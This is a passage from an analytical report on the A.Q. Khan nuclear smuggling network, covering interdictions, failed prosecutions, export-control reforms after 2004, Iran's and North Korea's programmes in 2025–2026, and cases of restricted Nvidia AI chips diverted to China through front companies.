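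Outsiders cannot check the count either. Governments say that publicity would expose their sources, and American officials admitted that they did not know of every operation because participants kept some secret from one another. No one knows how many shipments got through, and the March 2004 container became known only because its recipient reported it.

Washington also chose its targets selectively, using the PSI against trade with Iran, North Korea and Syria but not against friendly states such as India and Pakistan, although both had built secret nuclear purchasing networks. China, India and Pakistan attended the 2008 conference as non-participants, and all three had questioned the legality of interdictions.

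### The PSI in 2025 and 2026

The PSI had 116 endorsing states in June 2026, according to INSS's *NDU Facilitates Counterproliferation Tabletop Exercise During Nordic-Baltic PSI Engagement in Norway* (2026). Cambodia, whose flag the Sosan flew, is among them. China is not on the Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024), and its absence limits the PSI's reach at a large source of industrial goods and at some of the world's busiest ports. Endorsement is only a political commitment, so it gives little indication of what a government will do when a suspect ship arrives.

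Most of the PSI's visible activity is training. Experts from 26 countries met in Tokyo on 2–4 December 2025 for an exercise that included naval drills off Japan's Boso Peninsula and port searches in Tokyo Bay. In a joint statement published by the Australian Department of Defence (2025), the participants promised to carry out UN resolutions on North Korea and those recently reapplied to Iran. These resolutions give governments legal grounds for seizures that the PSI itself does not provide. The participants also repeated a warning from the PSI's twentieth-anniversary meeting in 2023 about cryptocurrency payments and "intangible technology transfers", such as sending designs electronically. Such transfers seriously limit the whole approach because navies cannot intercept designs sent by email.

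France hosted another exercise that December. In June 2026 more than sixty officials from 13 countries met in Oslo and worked through hypothetical smuggling cases. New Zealand then held an exercise in Auckland for 150 experts from 30 countries, according to VOA's *뉴질랜드서 30개국 ‘대량살상무기 확산 차단 훈련’…대북 제재 결의 이행 강조* (2026). Singapore is due to host the next in that series in 2027. The Proliferation Security Initiative has no permanent staff, which may explain why press releases on eight events, some of them two years old, all carry the date 14 November 2025 on its *PSI Statements and Press Releases* page.

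These exercises may improve cooperation, but they are not evidence that governments are catching more shipments. According to a 2023 RUSI commentary, no interdiction in the previous twenty years had been quite as significant as that of the BBC China.

Enforcement at sea continues under other rules. On 4 June 2026 American forces boarded the MT Davina, a sanctioned ship in the Indian Ocean that they accused of supporting Iran. DVIDS's *USINDOPACOM Conducts Maritime Interdiction Operation in International Waters* (2026), a US military notice, says the ship was stateless and does not mention the PSI. New Zealand's navy spent part of 2026 looking for ships evading UN sanctions on North Korea. According to The Maritime Executive's *New Zealand Conducts UN Patrol Targeting North Korean Sanctions Avoidance*, its frigate monitored seven suspect vessels and broadcast 60 radio warnings. The frigate's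 mission was to report the ships, some of which hide their identity by painting over their names or switching off their tracking signals.

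## Why the network ran for so long and how few were punished

By the time the BBC China docked at Taranto in October 2003, Dutch officials had suspected Khan for almost thirty years. Laufer writes that they began to monitor him soon after he joined FDO in 1972, because he kept asking for technical information that his work did not require. Other governments later had warnings too. Most of the warnings in the table come from Laufer, Breivik and Toft, and Albright and Hinderstein. The Dutch evidence about Henk Slebos, a friend of Khan's from university, comes from *Project Butter Factory* (2007), in which Slijper, an arms-trade campaigner, quotes declassified government papers.

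| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Khan asked suspicious questions at a Swiss trade fair | Dutch authorities had him moved to other work and kept watching |
| April 1977 | Slebos's former employer reported that Slebos had centrifuge drawings and had visited Pakistan several times | The Dutch security service decided not to investigate |
| 1979 | American intelligence learned of the enrichment plant at Kahuta | Washington cut off aid, then resumed it in 1981 |
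| 1983 | The State Department recorded that Pakistan's weapons programme used stolen European technology | Military aid continued until 1990 |
| 1990–91 | Two American officials heard from Pakistan's army chief, by their account, about nuclear help for Iran | The administration did little and apparently did not tell its successor |
| 1995 | UN inspectors found the Iraqi memo about Khan's offer | The IAEA investigated without a conclusion |
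| By 2000 | American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network | Agencies went on collecting information until the 2003 seizure |

Not all of these warnings were solid. The army chief, General Mirza Aslam Beg, calls one of the American accounts of 1990–91 a lie. But some of the evidence was public. In 1999 Pakistan's government published an advertisement about nuclear exports that listed gas centrifuges among the goods. At an arms fair in Karachi in November 2000, Khan's laboratory offered brochures for nuclear technology, and its staff told a reporter from Jane's, a defence publisher, that the government had approved the export of everything on offer.

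### Pakistan as an ally

The United States needed Pakistan's help to support the Afghan resistance after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, so it waived its nuclear sanctions on Pakistan from 1981 to 1989. From 1985, American law allowed aid only if the president was convinced that Pakistan had no nuclear weapon. Successive presidents gave that assurance, although according to Laufer, Pakistan first had enough enriched uranium for a bomb in the mid-1980s. In 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, President George H.W. Bush could no longer give the assurance, and military aid stopped. Given the timing, new intelligence alone probably doesn't explain the change.

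The United States needed Pakistan less in the 1990s, when the network supplied Iran and Libya, so the war in Afghanistan does not explain why Washington failed to act then. According to Albright, American intelligence agencies believed early in that decade that Pakistan had given Iran drawings and tools, but they lacked the proof to win political support for acting. After September 2001 the United States needed Pakistan's help again, now against Al Qaeda. Albright and Hinderstein complained in 2005 that Washington still put that help ahead of unravelling the Pakistani side of the network.

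American pressure sometimes worked. President Pervez Musharraf removed Khan from his laboratory in March 2001, and a report for the US Congress attributes this to American insistence. But that December, Tahir signed the contract for centrifuge parts with SCOPE in Malaysia. By then the network had workshops and traders outside Pakistan, so Khan could operate without the laboratory.

### Watching instead of arresting

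Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands in 1975 and again in 1986 not to detain Khan (Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005)). He said the Americans wanted all the information the Dutch had and wanted Khan free so that they could follow him (Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA’s request*).

The intelligence services had a reasonable argument for waiting. An arrest removes one buyer but warns his partners, who can change their companies and routes before anyone identifies them. Waiting produced useful results for German intelligence, whose informant Ernst Piffl ran TEAM, the company that had bought inverters for Pakistan. Piffl revealed his cooperation at the end of his trial in 1998, but Khan kept sending him orders until 2001. German officials learned from their correspondence that Slebos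 was arranging a shipment, which was intercepted and turned out to contain ball bearings for centrifuges. Waiting also produced the evidence that forced Pakistan to act. Musharraf has said that Washington gave him no proof of Khan's sales until autumn 2003. Early in 2004, Secretary of State Colin Powell told him that the Americans knew so much that they would soon make it public, and Pakistan detained Khan.

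Critics reply that Western agencies missed the most important developments. According to Laufer, the agencies failed to notice when Khan turned from buying for Pakistan to selling abroad in the mid-1980s. Libya still received its weapon drawings and many centrifuge parts after the agencies had penetrated the network. The CIA's director, George Tenet, said in a 2004 speech quoted by the opinion column *Clandestine* that the network had been "shaving years off" several states' weapons programmes.

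Waiting to arrest Khan was easier to defend in 2000 than in 1975. By 2000 his designs had spread to several countries, and arresting him would have left the workshops running. In October 1975 he was still in the Netherlands. Pakistan had already begun ordering parts, so arresting him then would not have ended its programme, but it might have kept the programme's future head out of Pakistan. He was transferred to another job, which probably only alerted him that he was under suspicion.

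The evidence for the CIA's requests is testimony given decades later, and the witnesses disagree. Richard Barlow, who analysed Pakistan's programme for the CIA from the mid-1980s, told Slijper that American diplomats constantly pressed the Dutch about Slebos and Khan, and that Dutch inaction was frustrating. Lubbers had a motive to blame Washington, and Barlow had no first-hand knowledge of 1975. Both may be right about the 1980s if the State Department wanted arrests while the CIA's operations officers wanted to keep watching. Lubbers also admitted that his government had not regarded the matter as a Dutch responsibility, which is more convincing because it reflects poorly on him.

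### What the law allowed

Police and prosecutors often had little to charge anyone with. In September 1979 Dutch customs officers stopped a last batch of 300 steel rotor tubes for Pakistan. Managers at the manufacturer, VDT, were convinced that the tubes were for centrifuges, but a court cleared the company in 1984 because prosecutors had not proved that the tubes had been developed specifically for centrifuges. A senior foreign ministry official complained in a secret memo that exports to Pakistan, including "supposed bomb-parts", were continuing and that nobody could stop them.

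Slebos worked within the same limits. In 1981 and 1982 he asked manufacturers for steel hemispheres and a high-pressure barrel that Dutch officials thought could be bomb components. The officials saw little chance of winning in court, so they warned the manufacturers not to deal with him. In 1983 they caught him sending an American oscilloscope, an instrument for measuring electrical signals, to Pakistan through the Emirates. An appeals court gave him a suspended sentence and fined him 20,000 guilders. One of his companies had made 450,000 guilders in profit in 1981 alone.

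Governments could have changed these laws sooner. After Slebos tried to export 10,000 small steel balls of the size used in Dutch centrifuges, the Dutch economics ministry drafted a rule in 1986 to control such exports, but for unknown reasons never put it into force. Germany reformed its licensing rules and criminal law in the early 1990s, according to *Pakistan's Rise to Nuclear Power and the Contribution of German Companies*, a summary from the Frankfurt peace research institute PRIF. Piffl was then sentenced to three and a half years in prison for exporting centrifuge parts (exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*), and in 2005 another middleman, Rainer Vollmerich, was sentenced to just over seven.

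The law does little to explain why Dutch prosecutors did not retry Khan himself after his conviction collapsed in 1985. They said he was out of reach in Pakistan, but Breivik and Toft report that he travelled to the Netherlands repeatedly in the 1980s. According to Space War, Lubbers said the government dropped the case on the CIA's advice.

### What Pakistan's government knew

On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television, in English, and said there had never been "any kind of authority for these activities from the government", according to The Dispatch's *The Lasting Legacy of A.Q. Khan* (2021). Musharraf gave him a conditional pardon within a day and placed him under house arrest. Arms Control Today reported that in 2008, after a new government had relaxed the restrictions, Khan told journalists that Musharraf had made him a scapegoat and that the government had known everything.

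Neither statement is good evidence by itself. Khan made the first in custody and received a pardon for it, and he made the second when he wanted to restore his reputation. He also contradicted himself about who had approved the sales to Iran, blaming associates of Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto on one occasion and army officers on another.

Musharraf's government maintained that Khan had acted alone for money. It could point to his hotel in Mali and his houses, which he could not have bought on an official salary. Scientists at the laboratory supposedly warned the authorities about him in 1998, which would have been unnecessary if he had been carrying out orders. The network sent whole centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran and Libya, so Musharraf was unconvincing when he argued that Khan had mostly sold knowledge, which no guard could detect.

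Those who suspect the state point to the army's control of security around the laboratory. Khan could use cargo planes, and customs officers did not inspect his goods. Military personnel travelled with him to North Korea. Khan said that General Jehangir Karamat, the army chief from the mid-1990s, knew of the exchange of enrichment technology for missiles, which Karamat denies. The most useful evidence is an admission by Beg, because it damages him and he had little reason to invent it. Beg has admitted that Khan told him about a transfer of used centrifuges to Iran, and says Khan assured him the machines were outdated and would not help Iran much in the short run.

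An army chief's knowledge does not prove that the government approved the sale. Bhutto said she had forbidden nuclear exports, and Beg had refused her access to the laboratory while she was prime minister. Albright and Rietz conclude that Khan acted without government authority in Iran and Libya and went beyond what the government had approved in North Korea. This seems right for Libya, because much of what Libya ordered never passed through Pakistan. For Iran, it depends on whether "government" includes an army chief who knew of a shipment and let it go ahead.

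Khan also wrote his own version of events. In 2006 his daughter said that the family had it and would release it only if someone killed him or he disappeared. Khan died of complications from COVID-19 in October 2021.

### What happened to the network's members

Albright and Rietz estimate that the network had more than fifty key people. By early 2007 prosecutors in eight countries had charged about fifteen. Pakistan questioned up to 25 of the laboratory's employees and prosecuted none. The table gives the main outcomes.

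| Name | Country | Charge | Result | Time served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan | Pakistan | None | Confession and pardon, 2004 | About five years' house arrest |
| B.S.A. Tahir | Malaysia | None | Detention under a security law | Four years |
| Urs Tinner | Switzerland | Breaking the law on war materiel | Plea bargain, 2012 | 4.2 years, before trial |
| Marco Tinner | Switzerland | Same | Plea bargain, 2012 | 2.4 years, before trial |
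| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | Same | Two-year sentence on probation, 2012 | Five months, before trial |
| Gotthard Lerch | Germany | Illegal exports | Five and a half years, 2008 | Two years, including a year in Switzerland |
| Gerhard Wisser | South Africa | Illegal exports | 18 years, but not in prison | Five-year conditional term, mostly house arrest |
| Daniel Geiges | South Africa | Illegal exports | 13 years, suspended, 2008 | Five-year conditional term, mostly house arrest |
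| Johan Meyer | South Africa | Nuclear trafficking | Charges dropped in return for evidence | Six days |
| Henk Slebos | Netherlands | Illegal exports to Pakistan | 18 months, six of them suspended, 2009 | Twelve months to serve |

The verdict against Slebos was the first to leave him, after appeal, with a prison sentence that was not fully suspended. *Sentence for key AQ Khan middleman marks decades of failed Dutch export* (2009), a press release from the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel, notes that it came about thirty years after officials learned of his trade with Khan. Tahir, who was never charged, spent longer in custody than most of the men who were convicted.

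### Why the cases fell apart

Lerch's first trial, in Mannheim in 2006, collapsed partly because of secret evidence. His lawyers complained that they could not take notes on classified files and did not know whether they could use them in court, according to JURIST's *Nuclear secrets trial begins for German engineer* (2006). DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia* reports that the court stopped the trial after finding that the government had withheld documents. A leaked American embassy report, WikiLeaks' *Cable 07BERLIN2239* (2007), gives two other reasons, a dispute over jurisdiction and Germany's unanswered requests for legal help from Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Malaysia and South Africa.

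The second trial ended in a bargain that capped the sentence at six years, according to another cable, published by Scoop. Prosecutors first alleged that Lerch had earned about €28 million, but by the end they had lowered the figure to €3.5 million (The Jerusalem Post's *German guilty of aiding Libya with nukes*). He escaped the heavier penalties because they could not prove that he had knowingly helped a weapons programme. On the day of the verdict, a prosecutor said that Lerch had not belonged to Khan's network, according to DW's *Nuclear Advice* (2008).

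The Tinners signed a $1 million contract with a CIA front company in June 2003, and American officials pressed the Swiss to treat them leniently. The Swiss cabinet blocked the prosecution of CIA agents and secretly ordered the destruction of about 900,000 files from the Tinner case. Destroying spare copies of nuclear designs might have been sensible, but Albright and Rietz say ministers hoped the case would collapse. The case survived because officials had overlooked some copies and had already sent others abroad.

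The judges disliked the plea bargain that followed, which set the penalties at a fifth of the maximum. They accepted it because so much evidence was gone that a full trial might have failed. They gave the Tinners little credit for helping the CIA, since the three would not explain what they had contributed and seemed to have helped mainly for money and out of fear.

The decision to watch the network later made its members harder to prosecute, because intelligence agencies had gathered much of what they knew from informants and secret operations that they did not want to expose in court. Governments also kept information from one another. Albright and Hinderstein found that some prosecutors did not know what investigators abroad had discovered about their own citizens. The United States and the IAEA ran separate investigations, partly because American officials feared leaks from the agency.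 Early publicity about the BBC China may also have given members of the network time to destroy records.

It is doubtful that the Swiss convictions will deter others, though Albright and Rietz think they will. The Tinners paid only court costs and fines that were small compared with what they had earned from Tahir. The judges suspected the Tinners of hiding some of the money but could not find out how much, because most of the accounts had been destroyed.

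## What states changed after 2004

SCOPE broke no Malaysian law by exporting centrifuge parts, and traders in Dubai faced few export laws. After the network became public, governments began working to get every country to adopt export laws and to give officials more power over goods and sites that the old rules had not covered.

| Reform | Gap it addressed | How Khan's network had used the gap |
|---|---|---|
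| UN Security Council Resolution 1540, April 2004 | Countries without export laws, and uncontrolled brokering and transit | Parts passed through Dubai with few checks |
| NSG catch-all decision, May 2004 | Goods just outside the control lists | European companies supplied unlisted tools for Libya's workshop |
| Wider use of the IAEA's Additional Protocol | Undeclared plants and unreported exports | Iran and Libya built in secret while under full-scope safeguards |
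| National laws in Pakistan (2004), the Emirates (2007) and Malaysia (2010) | Workshops, traders and ports in particular countries | SCOPE needed no licence |

### A law for every country

In September 2003, shortly before the BBC China seizure, President Bush asked the UN Security Council to call on all UN members to criminalise the spread of weapons of mass destruction and adopt strict export controls. The Council went further and required these steps in *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which it passed unanimously on 28 April 2004 under the part of the UN Charter that makes its decisions binding.

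The UN Security Council's resolution obliges every state to prohibit private parties from acquiring or trafficking in such weapons. States must also control the export, transit, trans-shipment and re-export of related goods, as well as the financing and transport of that trade. They must punish violations of their export laws, though the penalties can be civil instead of criminal. The Arms Control Association points out that the resolution's references to brokering and trans-shipment match how buyers get dual-use goods. Pakistan, which was outside the NPT and every supplier group, had previously made no explicit international commitment to control its exports, according to *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network* (Blackford, 2005).

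Many governments objected to the way the Council had made these rules. It normally uses its binding powers against a particular threat, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. This time its 15 members made general and permanent law for 191 states, 176 of which had no vote. The United States had first negotiated the text among the five permanent members, which caused "some consternation" among the rest, according to *Appendix 11A. United Nations Security*, a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Pakistan, an elected member, argued that the Council should not legislate for the world, but voted in favour.

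The argument for the resolution is that a treaty would have taken years and bound only the countries that joined, so a smuggler could have moved to one that stayed out. That seems a good enough reason for what the Council did, but the objection had practical consequences. Each government has to write, fund and enforce its own export law, and Blackford expected those that saw the resolution as an imposition to do this badly.

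The resolution concentrates on "non-state actors", people who act without a state's lawful authority. Whether Khan was one depends on which account of Pakistan's role is right. That question matters less if, as the British institute Chatham House reads the resolution, the duty to keep export controls applies to dangerous goods whoever the buyer is. A licensing officer who cannot identify a front company's real customer would then have to stop the sale whether or not that customer was a state.

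The Council gave states six months to report on what they had done and set up a two-year committee to examine the reports. It has since extended the committee's mandate to 2032. More than 180 of the UN's 193 members have filed at least one report, but a government can report a law that its customs officers never apply. The committee does not require any particular control list, according to the WTO's *United Nations Security Council resolutions and export controls*, so two countries can both comply while controlling different goods. The committee also cannot punish anyone. Blackford's main criticism was that nobody can show that a country's controls are inadequate until something has got through.

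### Goods that are on no list

The NSG had a proposal from the European Union for dealing with unlisted goods. Its consultative group confirmed agreement on the text in March 2004 (USINFO (2004)), and the full membership adopted it at Göteborg in May. Members should require a licence for an unlisted item if it is, or may be, intended for a "nuclear explosive activity", according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Are there provisions to control items that are not listed on the control lists?*

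Germany had shown the value of such a catch-all control in 2003, when an exporter wanted to send aluminium tubing to North Korea. The metal was slightly too weak to be on the dual-use list. German officials stopped the shipment because they concluded that North Korea would make the tubing into casings for G-2 centrifuges, the design Khan had translated at FDO in 1974.

A catch-all control works only if somebody recognises what the goods are for and has the political backing to refuse the sale. British experts had needed about a year to work out what the Swindon inverters were for. Blackford doubted that new supplier countries, or even some NSG members, could meet both conditions. Catch-all controls also depend on judgement, so one government may stop a sale that another allows.

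Buyers could still exploit gaps in what governments told one another. Asher Karni, an Israeli middleman, wanted triggered spark gaps for Pakistan, and a French company told him he would need an export licence. He went to an American company instead and gave the destination as South Africa, which required no licence. No licence had been formally refused in France, so there was no refusal to share through the Nuclear Suppliers Group's system. Albright and Hinderstein wanted members to share important approvals as well, since an order for a lathe looks much more suspicious when the same buyer has just ordered rotor steel elsewhere.

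In June 2005 the NSG also made effective export controls in the buyer's country a criterion for nuclear supplies. This was a sensible response to what had happened in Turkey and South Africa, although each exporting government still has to judge whether the buyer country's controls are effective.

The group could not agree on two other American proposals at Göteborg. One would have limited nuclear supplies to countries with an Additional Protocol. The Arms Control Association reported that Argentina and Brazil, which had not adopted one, had reservations, and that Russia wanted the condition to cover only enrichment and reprocessing exports. The other proposal, which several members opposed, would have banned sales of those two technologies to countries that did not already have them. In 2011 the group settled for a rule close to Russia's version of the first proposal.

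### More access for inspectors

The Additional Protocol predates the exposure of Khan's network. The IAEA approved the model text in 1997, in response to Iraq's secret programme. A state that accepts the protocol gives inspectors more information and access to more places. It must report exports of trigger-list equipment and declare certain manufacturing, such as centrifuge rotor production.

Malaysia had no protocol in force when SCOPE was shipping its parts. Blackford shows that the protocol's export list clearly covers those parts, although the police argued that they would have been exempt because they were not complete centrifuges. SCOPE would not have had to declare making them, however, because the manufacturing list is narrower.

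South Africa's case is more discouraging because the protocol was in force there, and the authorities still did not know that Tradefin was building part of an enrichment plant. A government can report only the exports it knows about, and smugglers describe their goods as something else. Albright and Hinderstein therefore thought reports on dual-use exports would be more useful. A machine tool is often exported with a genuine licence and a false statement of its use, and an IAEA analyst could compare that statement with the importing country's other purchases.

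The agency has moved some way in this direction without new legal powers. In 2004 it set up a small unit to analyse covert nuclear trade. It also asks companies, through their governments, to report suspicious enquiries like Karni's to the French company, though nobody is required to do so.

In February 2004, fewer than 20 percent of UN members had approved the protocol. It was in force in 69 countries by July 2005 and is now in force in more than 140. But countries choose whether to accept it. Iran applied it from late 2003 until early 2006 and from 2016 until February 2021, stopping both times during disputes over its nuclear programme. The inspectors' authority also depends on a connection with nuclear material, so they have limited rights to investigate weapons research that uses none.

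### Pakistan, the Emirates and Malaysia

Pakistan's parliament passed an export control act in September 2004, with prison sentences of up to 14 years. In 2005 Albright and Hinderstein wrote that Pakistan had not yet faced the difficult task of making its controls work. They saw prosecuting Khan's Pakistani associates as a necessary first step, but Pakistan never did so. The act also covers only what leaves Pakistan, not what its nuclear programme buys abroad. In January 2020 American prosecutors charged five men with buying American goods for that programme through a front company in Rawalpindi.

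In 2007, the United Arab Emirates adopted a law on controlled goods that covers re-export and transit. In June 2010, the Emirati press reported the closure of about 40 companies suspected of sending dual-use or otherwise prohibited goods to Iran, which is some evidence of enforcement. The closures came just after the Security Council tightened its sanctions on Iran, so the law may not have been the main reason for them.

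Malaysia took the longest, passing its Strategic Trade Act in 2010, six years after the police report on SCOPE. The act requires permits for listed goods and covers brokers, transit and unlisted goods meant for weapons. Under it, SCOPE would have needed a permit for its centrifuge parts, and Tahir would have had to register as a broker. A law like this mainly helps when a company doesn't know what it is making, because it gives officials a reason to ask about the goods.

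Economic and political considerations, rather than fear of nuclear weapons, probably moved these governments to act. Blackford cites a study of 20 countries which found that such considerations did more to explain whether they implemented export controls. A Malaysian deputy minister said in 2005 that Tahir had exposed the country to possible sanctions and even attack by the "big powers". The Emirates were preparing to buy nuclear power reactors and needed exporters to trust them. Such motives can produce a good law, but they give a government less reason to pay for inspections that hurt its own port's business.

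### The treaty that ElBaradei wanted

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, wanted to replace this mixture of voluntary and national controls. In *Saving Ourselves From Self-Destruction* (12 February 2004), he called the existing system a "gentlemen's agreement" that left out many countries with growing industries. He asked for "binding, treaty-based controls" that would apply to everyone and preserve the right to peaceful nuclear technology.

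He gave no details, but Albright and Hinderstein worked out what such a treaty might contain. Countries would adopt common export laws and declare their sensitive exports, and an international body, probably the IAEA, would have the right to check the declarations and investigate illegal purchases. Unlike Resolution 1540, their plan would let inspectors find bad controls before a shipment got through. The Spanish lathe that ended up in Libya had passed through South Africa and Dubai. If all the governments on its route had declared it, an inspector could have asked why a large and expensive machine kept moving between countries.

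Governments never negotiated the treaty. ElBaradei apparently recognised how hard that would be, and in an Arms Control Today interview he also suggested the smaller step of sending sensitive items only to countries that had accepted the Additional Protocol. Exporters probably had several reasons to prefer voluntary groups. The NSG can change a list at a meeting, while a treaty amendment may need approval from dozens of parliaments. NSG members also decide for themselves whom to supply, and in 2008 they exempted India by consensus. Under a treaty, they would have had to open their companies' export records to inspectors, and developing countries would probably have demanded guaranteed access to technology in return.

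Countries outside the groups had more reason to want a treaty. Malaysia had long criticised the NSG as discriminatory, and the German analyst Harald Müller compared following its rules without a vote to taxation without representation. But a treaty most needed the agreement of the exporters who would have had to give up the most. Their choice was understandable, though it left the problem of workshops in non-member countries to national governments and Resolution 1540.

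### What buyers did next

Iran kept buying equipment abroad after 2004. The Chinese businessman Sihai Cheng arranged for more than a thousand American pressure gauges to reach Iran between 2009 and 2011. An employee of the manufacturer's Shanghai subsidiary helped obtain export licences by naming false Chinese end users. Photographs from the Natanz enrichment plant show gauges of the same make on its centrifuges. An American court sentenced Cheng to nine years in prison in 2016. The reforms had covered both the country and the goods, since China had joined the NSG in 2004 and the gauges needed a licence. The buyers evaded the controls with the same kind of false certificate that Khan's network had used.

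In 2013 a court in Hamburg convicted four men of helping Iran to buy valves for its heavy-water reactor at Arak. Some of the valves had gone from Germany through Turkey. Both cases ended in convictions within a few years of the sales, whereas it took thirty years to imprison Slebos, so enforcement had improved, at least for the sales that investigators found.

The record on North Korea is poorer. In 2009 a UN committee sanctioned Namchongang, a North Korean trading company, over Japanese vacuum pumps found at a nuclear site and purchases of aluminium tubes. However, some of this buying took place before 2004. A UN panel of experts investigated North Korea's purchases until April 2024, when it closed because Russia had vetoed its renewal.

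No private network comparable to Khan's has come to light since 2004. The reforms may have contributed, because a supplier who repeated Tahir's arrangements in Malaysia or Dubai would now be breaking the law there. Blackford also reasonably argued that controls in general had worked at least partly, because otherwise Iran and Libya could have bought from established companies and would not have needed Khan.

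The absence of a known network is weak evidence that none exists. Khan sold to foreign governments for more than fifteen years before the public found out. His best customers also stopped needing a supplier. Blackford wrote in 2005 that Iran and North Korea might soon be able to enrich uranium on an industrial scale with little outside help, and Iran was doing so within a few years. Few other governments seem to have been looking for centrifuges, which may explain the lack of sales. A state can also take the place of a private network. The United States concluded that North Korea had helped Syria build the reactor that Israel bombed in September 2007. Syria denied that it was a reactor, but the IAEA judged in 2011 that it very likely was.

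The network's designs are also still in circulation. Blackford warned that Khan's customers could become suppliers, as Khan himself had done.

### Iran after the strikes

By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. By the method Holdren used for reactor fuel, enriching uranium to that level takes about 97 percent of the work needed to reach bomb grade. The same method gives about eleven efficient bombs from this stock if no uranium is lost in processing. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the stock would be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran says its programme is peaceful.

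Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for twelve days that month. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's known enrichment plants. Iran had declared the remaining plant, at Isfahan, to the IAEA only on 12 June, and inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. They still do not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that was among the targets.

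The strikes that President Trump said had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme removed most of the country's known capacity to enrich uranium, which it had spent nearly forty years building. But nobody has shown that they removed the uranium Iran had already enriched. In June 2026, Grossi described a "widespread impression" that the stock was still near Isfahan, where it had been before the attacks (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, 2026). The strikes also could not remove what Iran's engineers had learned about making centrifuges.

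Because of the attacks, the IAEA also lost most of its ability to monitor the programme. Inspectors had been in Iran's facilities almost daily before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Iran later let them into some undamaged sites, but not the bombed ones. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear facilities. Heavy fighting wound down in April without a settlement. In September, inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant, and the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years.

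In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency wrote that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. This means that inspectors cannot account for the 440.9 kilograms or for another 8,599.6 kilograms at lower enrichment, not that Iran has diverted it. Iran refuses wider access while the United States threatens further attacks. The United States, Britain, France and Germany answer that no technical obstacle prevents the inspectors' return, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع* (2026). The newspaper also reports that the Institute for Science and International Security has seen Iran rapidly building a fortified tunnel complex between Isfahan and Natanz. The institute does not know the complex's purpose but says it cannot rule out a nuclear one.

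### North Korea's expansion

North Korea has faced no such attacks, and its programme is growing. It expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009, so the agency relies mainly on satellite images. On 18 November 2026, Grossi told the agency's board that enrichment plants were operating at Kangson and Yongbyon and that North Korea was building another at Yongbyon. By late October, workers had finished the outside of a new extension to the original Yongbyon plant, according to Arab News' *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026).

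North Korea may have more enrichment plants than these. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) names Kusong as a third suspected location. A South Korean minister said in 2025 that four plants were running every day, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility, UN nuclear watchdog says* (2026). In April 2026 Grossi estimated the arsenal at a few dozen warheads and said the agency had seen no evidence of Russian technology in the weapons programme (Newsmax's *UN Watchdog* (2026)). Satellite images can show a new hall with the cooling equipment of an enrichment plant, but not who made the machines inside or where the metal came from.

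## How restricted AI chips reach buyers who are barred from them

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips. In late 2026, whether a chip can go to China depends mainly on how powerful it is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, normally refuses licences for the most powerful chips, such as Nvidia's B200. Since January 2026 it has considered chips up to about the level of the older H200 case by case, within limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth (BIS, 2026). The US government charges a 25 percent fee for allowing these sales, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Exporters need a licence to supply companies headquartered in China wherever they operate (CM Trade Law, 2026), so a Chinese company cannot get round the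 rules by ordering through a foreign office. But until November 2026 it could usually rent the same chips in a data centre abroad.

### Front companies and false end users

The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes an indictment of four people accused of using Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The company, which two of the defendants allegedly owned, never took part in a property deal despite its name. Another defendant allegedly supplied chips through his electronics company in Alabama. Prosecutors say the group faked contracts, lied about where the chips were going and received more than $3.89 million from China.

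The indictment covers four exports. In the first two, between October 2024 and January 2025, the group allegedly sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Investigators stopped the other two, which involved ten supercomputers containing H100 chips and, separately, 50 H200 chips.

A front company inside the United States is useful to a smuggler because a sale from one American company to another is not an export. Nobody needs a licence until the chips leave the country, and an honest seller may never learn that they have left.

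Court records in another case include messages about finding such partners. Fortune (2026) reports that in March 2024 Matthew Kelly, a New York marketing executive, allegedly sent his business partner, Stanley Yi Zheng, a draft sales pitch. Kelly wrote that he was looking for people who could find Chinese buyers for Nvidia chips or arrange a front company. Zheng allegedly replied 28 minutes later: "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA."

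The claims about Janford Realtor and about Kelly and Zheng are allegations, but a company called Hao Global has pleaded guilty. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, uses the plea deal in its report *Diversion and resale* (2026) to count 1,776 H100s that reached China.

The largest case concerns Super Micro, an American manufacturer that builds Nvidia's chips into servers. The Justice Department indicted several Super Micro employees and arrested an executive. Prosecutors accuse the employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company, called "Company-1" in the indictment, which sent them on to China through brokers. Company-1 allegedly had nowhere to store or use so many servers. Prosecutors give a specific figure only for April and May 2025, when they say $510 million worth of servers reached China, but they also allege that most of what Company-1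 ordered for the defendants went there.

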